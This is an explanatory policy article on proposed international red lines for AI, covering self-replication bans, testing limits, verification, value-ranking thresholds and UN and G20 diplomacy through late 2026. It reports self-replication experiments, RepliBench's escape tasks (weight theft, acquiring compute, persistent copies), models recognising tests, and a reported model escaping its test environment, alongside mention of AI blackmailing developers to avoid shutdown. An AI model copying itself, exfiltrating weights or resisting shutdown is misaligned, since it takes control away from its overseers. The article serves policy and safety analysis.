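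Regulators in other industries, however, don't demand certainty. The FAA approves airliners with a small calculated chance of disaster, and drug regulators approve medicines with known side effects. If AI regulators did the same, a red line on what a system does would depend on a threshold they set for how confident testers must be that the system won't do it.

### What a ban on self-copying would need

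Supporters consider self-copying one of the easier behaviours to define because it involves identifiable actions. A working ban would need a definition, a test, an inspector and a consequence.

A red line on self-replication is hard to define. The Beijing statement covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. AI agents routinely start further sessions of the same model to share out a task, but a sensible definition would probably exclude this because the model's weights never leave the company's servers. It would include an agent that moved its weights to a computer outside its owner's control. The definition would also have to specify who can give approval. If a hobbyist tells an agent to install itself on a rented server, a human has approved the copy, but nobody responsible for public safety has.

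A bigger difficulty is that the scientists forbade AI systems from even being able to copy themselves without approval and assistance. In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University gave two open-weight models, from Meta and Alibaba, the tools to operate a computer and told them to replicate themselves. Meta's model produced a running copy in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%. The models had no defences to overcome and the researchers had asked for the copies, so this was far from an escape. But if ability is the test, both models had crossed the line nine months before the Global Call began.

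A test could instead cover every step an escape would require. The UK's AI Security Institute published one in 2025 called RepliBench, with tasks for obtaining money and computers, stealing the model's weights, running the copy and keeping it going. The best model at the time scored above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks when given ten attempts at each task, although it struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that would last. Models have become much more capable since.

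Testing whether a model *would* copy itself is harder than testing whether it could. If a model never tries to copy itself in 1,000 realistic trials, testers can be 95% confident only that it tries less than about 3 times in 1,000. Over a billion real sessions, that rate would allow up to about 3 million attempts. A million trials without an attempt would lower that limit to about 3,000, but only if the model didn't recognise the trials as tests.

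An inspector might do better to check the facility where a model is stored than the model itself. Llama 3.1's 405 billion parameters take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. If the machines storing this file could send out no more than 10 gigabytes a day, smuggling it out would take at least 81 days, which gives the staff time to notice. An inspector could verify this cap without understanding how the model works. The campaign suggests an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but that agency's inspectors track uranium, which is much harder to duplicate than a file.

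Checks on the building don't help once a developer has published a model's weights. A strict red line on self-copying might therefore have to ban the open release of any model that could set up copies of itself. Z.ai, a Chinese company known for its open-weight models, has signed the Global Call but might not sign an agreement that included such a ban.

Finally, a red line must carry a penalty that applies before the harm occurs. Fining the developer won't bring back a model that has escaped, so the penalty must follow from failing a test or inspection. For example, a failed test could block the model's release. If a government ignored the line, the only penalty in the Beijing statement is exclusion from world markets, which other countries would find hard to impose on the US or China.

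### Does the call contain any red lines?

The signed text lists dangers such as engineered pandemics but no specific prohibitions. Examples of prohibitions are in a separate FAQ, where the organisers write that the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines". A critic can fairly object that 300 people have endorsed the idea of red lines while having different ones in mind.

The organisers reply that scientists and diplomats should write the definitions. The ozone treaties are a precedent for agreeing on a goal first and working out the details later. The 1985 convention on protecting the ozone layer required no cuts in any chemical, and two years later governments added the Montreal Protocol, which did. But they already knew which chemicals concerned them and could count the tonnes that factories produced. Negotiators on AI would have to agree on what to measure as well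 as how much to allow.

The organisers say that the same six areas came up in every workshop they held after the launch: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. Agreeing on specific limits within these areas is harder, much as countries agree that drunk driving is dangerous but disagree on how much a driver may drink.

### Vague words and arbitrary numbers

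One of the campaign's example red lines would forbid deploying AI systems that "facilitate" the development of weapons of mass destruction. A search engine facilitates it a little, and Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help significantly. The rule might therefore ban nothing if "facilitate" is read narrowly, but it would ban products already on sale if the word is read broadly.

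The OECD post proposes to deal with vagueness by defining what is clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. It applies this approach to power-seeking and suggests forbidding actions that leave a system with "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". But an agent that installs useful software or asks for a database password has arguably done that, usually because its user wanted it to.

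Supporters have a better answer to the complaint that any precise line would be arbitrary. Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit on catastrophic failures and the 0.08% blood alcohol limit for drivers are arbitrary too, but a line can be useful without marking a jump in danger, as long as everyone can tell which side they are on. This argument doesn't justify vaguely worded limits, and most of the campaign's examples are still defined in words rather than numbers.

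### Who would verify compliance?

Some of the most candid criticism of the campaign comes from its supporters. In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed red lines at a closed meeting in London. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, many of them warned that the lines could become purely symbolic without technical means of enforcing them. They expected governments to claim exemptions for national security, and said that a rule requiring human control of weapons is difficult to verify because an officer who approves every target without thinking looks much like one who considers each carefully.

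One proposal was for governments to set the acceptable level of risk and license independent organisations to certify models against it, much as private laboratories certify electrical goods. A developer that failed certification could lose its licence to operate. This would give auditors the thresholds that the White House accord lacks, but certifiers would still have a conflict of interest if developers could choose and pay them.

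The experts also favoured cryptographic commitments. A developer would publish a short code computed from a model's file or its training records. An inspector could later recompute the code to check that nobody had altered the file or records, but this wouldn't show that the records were accurate to begin with.

### Lines over a model's values

A list of forbidden cases can cover only dangers that somebody has thought of. A rule that forbids a model from explaining how to make one nerve agent may not cover the next one. In *PRISM Risk Signal Framework*, Lee (2026) proposes setting red lines on what a model prioritizes when values conflict, and on which kinds of evidence and sources it relies on.

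Lee gave seven models scenarios in fields such as medicine, law and defence, each of which made them choose between two of ten values, such as security, power and kindness to people close to them. The measure is:

win rate = times the model chose a value ÷ times that value was one of the options

Each value was an option in 3,780 of the 18,900 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano chose security about 3,650 times, a win rate of 0.966, which crosses Lee's line of 0.95 for any single value. A model crosses another line if it ranks power among its top five values, but all seven models ranked it ninth or tenth. The full framework has 27 such warning signs, and Lee treats most of them as confirmed only if the ranking is abnormal and the gap between win rates is large.

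This number is attractive because anyone can check it by rerunning the test. One line on excessive concern for security might also cover thousands of situations that no list would name individually, from overriding a patient's wishes to suppressing a protest.

But the line marks what is unusual among seven models, not what is dangerous. If models across the industry came to value power more, a line based on their average would move too. Lee acknowledges that the thresholds are provisional and that nobody has yet confirmed that these rankings predict what models do when they write freely. A developer could also train a model to give better answers to the questions. A model with admirable priorities could still help a terrorist who convinced it that he was developing a vaccine. Lee presents the framework as a complement to lists of forbidden cases, and for now it looks more useful for deciding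 which models to examine closely.

### Does a line permit everything short of it?

If a treaty forbade AI from causing more than a million deaths, a company might treat 900,000 as acceptable. Real cases would be subtler. For example, a developer might advertise its compliance with international law even though its model could do nine-tenths of the work of making a weapon.

Lawmakers in other fields have dealt with this by keeping a general duty alongside the fixed limit, as Utah does for drivers and Britain does for nuclear operators. A treaty on AI could do the same, and supporters say red lines are not a complete solution. The political danger is that negotiators who have spent years agreeing on a short list may have little energy left for anything that isn't on it.

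### Where things stand in December 2026

No binding international agreement on red lines for AI exists. The campaign will almost certainly miss its deadline, which is less than four weeks away. The Council of Europe's convention on AI binds the countries that ratify it, but it contains no bans, only a provision that they consider whether bans are needed. The EU's bans are binding only within its market.

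The organisers had hoped that the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July, would define clear and verifiable red lines. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries attended. IISD reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, named red lines as one of four priorities. But the recurring themes CADE identifies in the co-chairs' summary are broader and include unequal access to AI, human rights and international cooperation.

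Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called on the countries that host AI development or supply it to unite around "agreed red lines", with independent verification, in a speech to the Human Rights Council on September 7 (*Volker Türk opening statement*, 2026). He said that AI is too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off.

By that standard, a line has already been crossed. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, notes that OpenAI confirmed in July that one of its models broke out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Fifteen state attorneys general demanded that evidence be preserved, but there was no agreed rule for what should happen to the model. Türk also said he was horrified by reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians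 in August. Such killings would cross another of the campaign's lines.

Later that month, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The campaign had wanted a UN resolution inviting treaty negotiations, or a ministerial statement launching them, by the end of 2026. The 21 countries' statement comes closest to that goal, but it does not start negotiations.

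The main obstacle is the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. President Trump told the General Assembly in September that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Earlier that month, at a US-hosted meeting, G20 ministers called on members to develop their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty" over emerging technologies. All 20 members agreed to the text, the US commerce secretary said in IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026).

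The campaign replies that an AI treaty could go ahead without the US, as the treaty banning landmines did without the largest military powers. But the landmine treaty mainly constrained the countries that joined it, whereas an AI treaty without the US would leave out most of the companies it was meant to restrain. Members of an AI treaty could still refuse to let those companies sell to them, as the Beijing scientists proposed, and losing access to a bloc that included the EU would cost the companies a lot of revenue. A sales ban wouldn't stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally, though.

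The experts in London had largely given up on a quick treaty. They preferred to use public purchasing, model laws that countries can adapt, and existing treaties. Some suggested that courts could interpret the Biological Weapons Convention to cover help from AI, which would avoid negotiating a new and possibly weaker text. This approach would be slower and patchier, but it wouldn't require the US and China to sign anything new.

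Guterres has kept pressing for a broader agreement. On November 23, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, he urged countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify their risks. He also repeated his call to open negotiations on a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Guterres is stepping down after ten years, as Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues note in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (2026), so his successor will have to pursue all of this.

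Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact". In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham sets out four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
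- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these goals yet has a threshold or a penalty. According to the government's own AI Security Institute, nobody knows how to guarantee the first. The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and those standards may be more specific.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law. The US has just persuaded the G20 to leave AI policy to individual countries, so Britain's plan gives the US considerable influence over when British developers face a binding limit.
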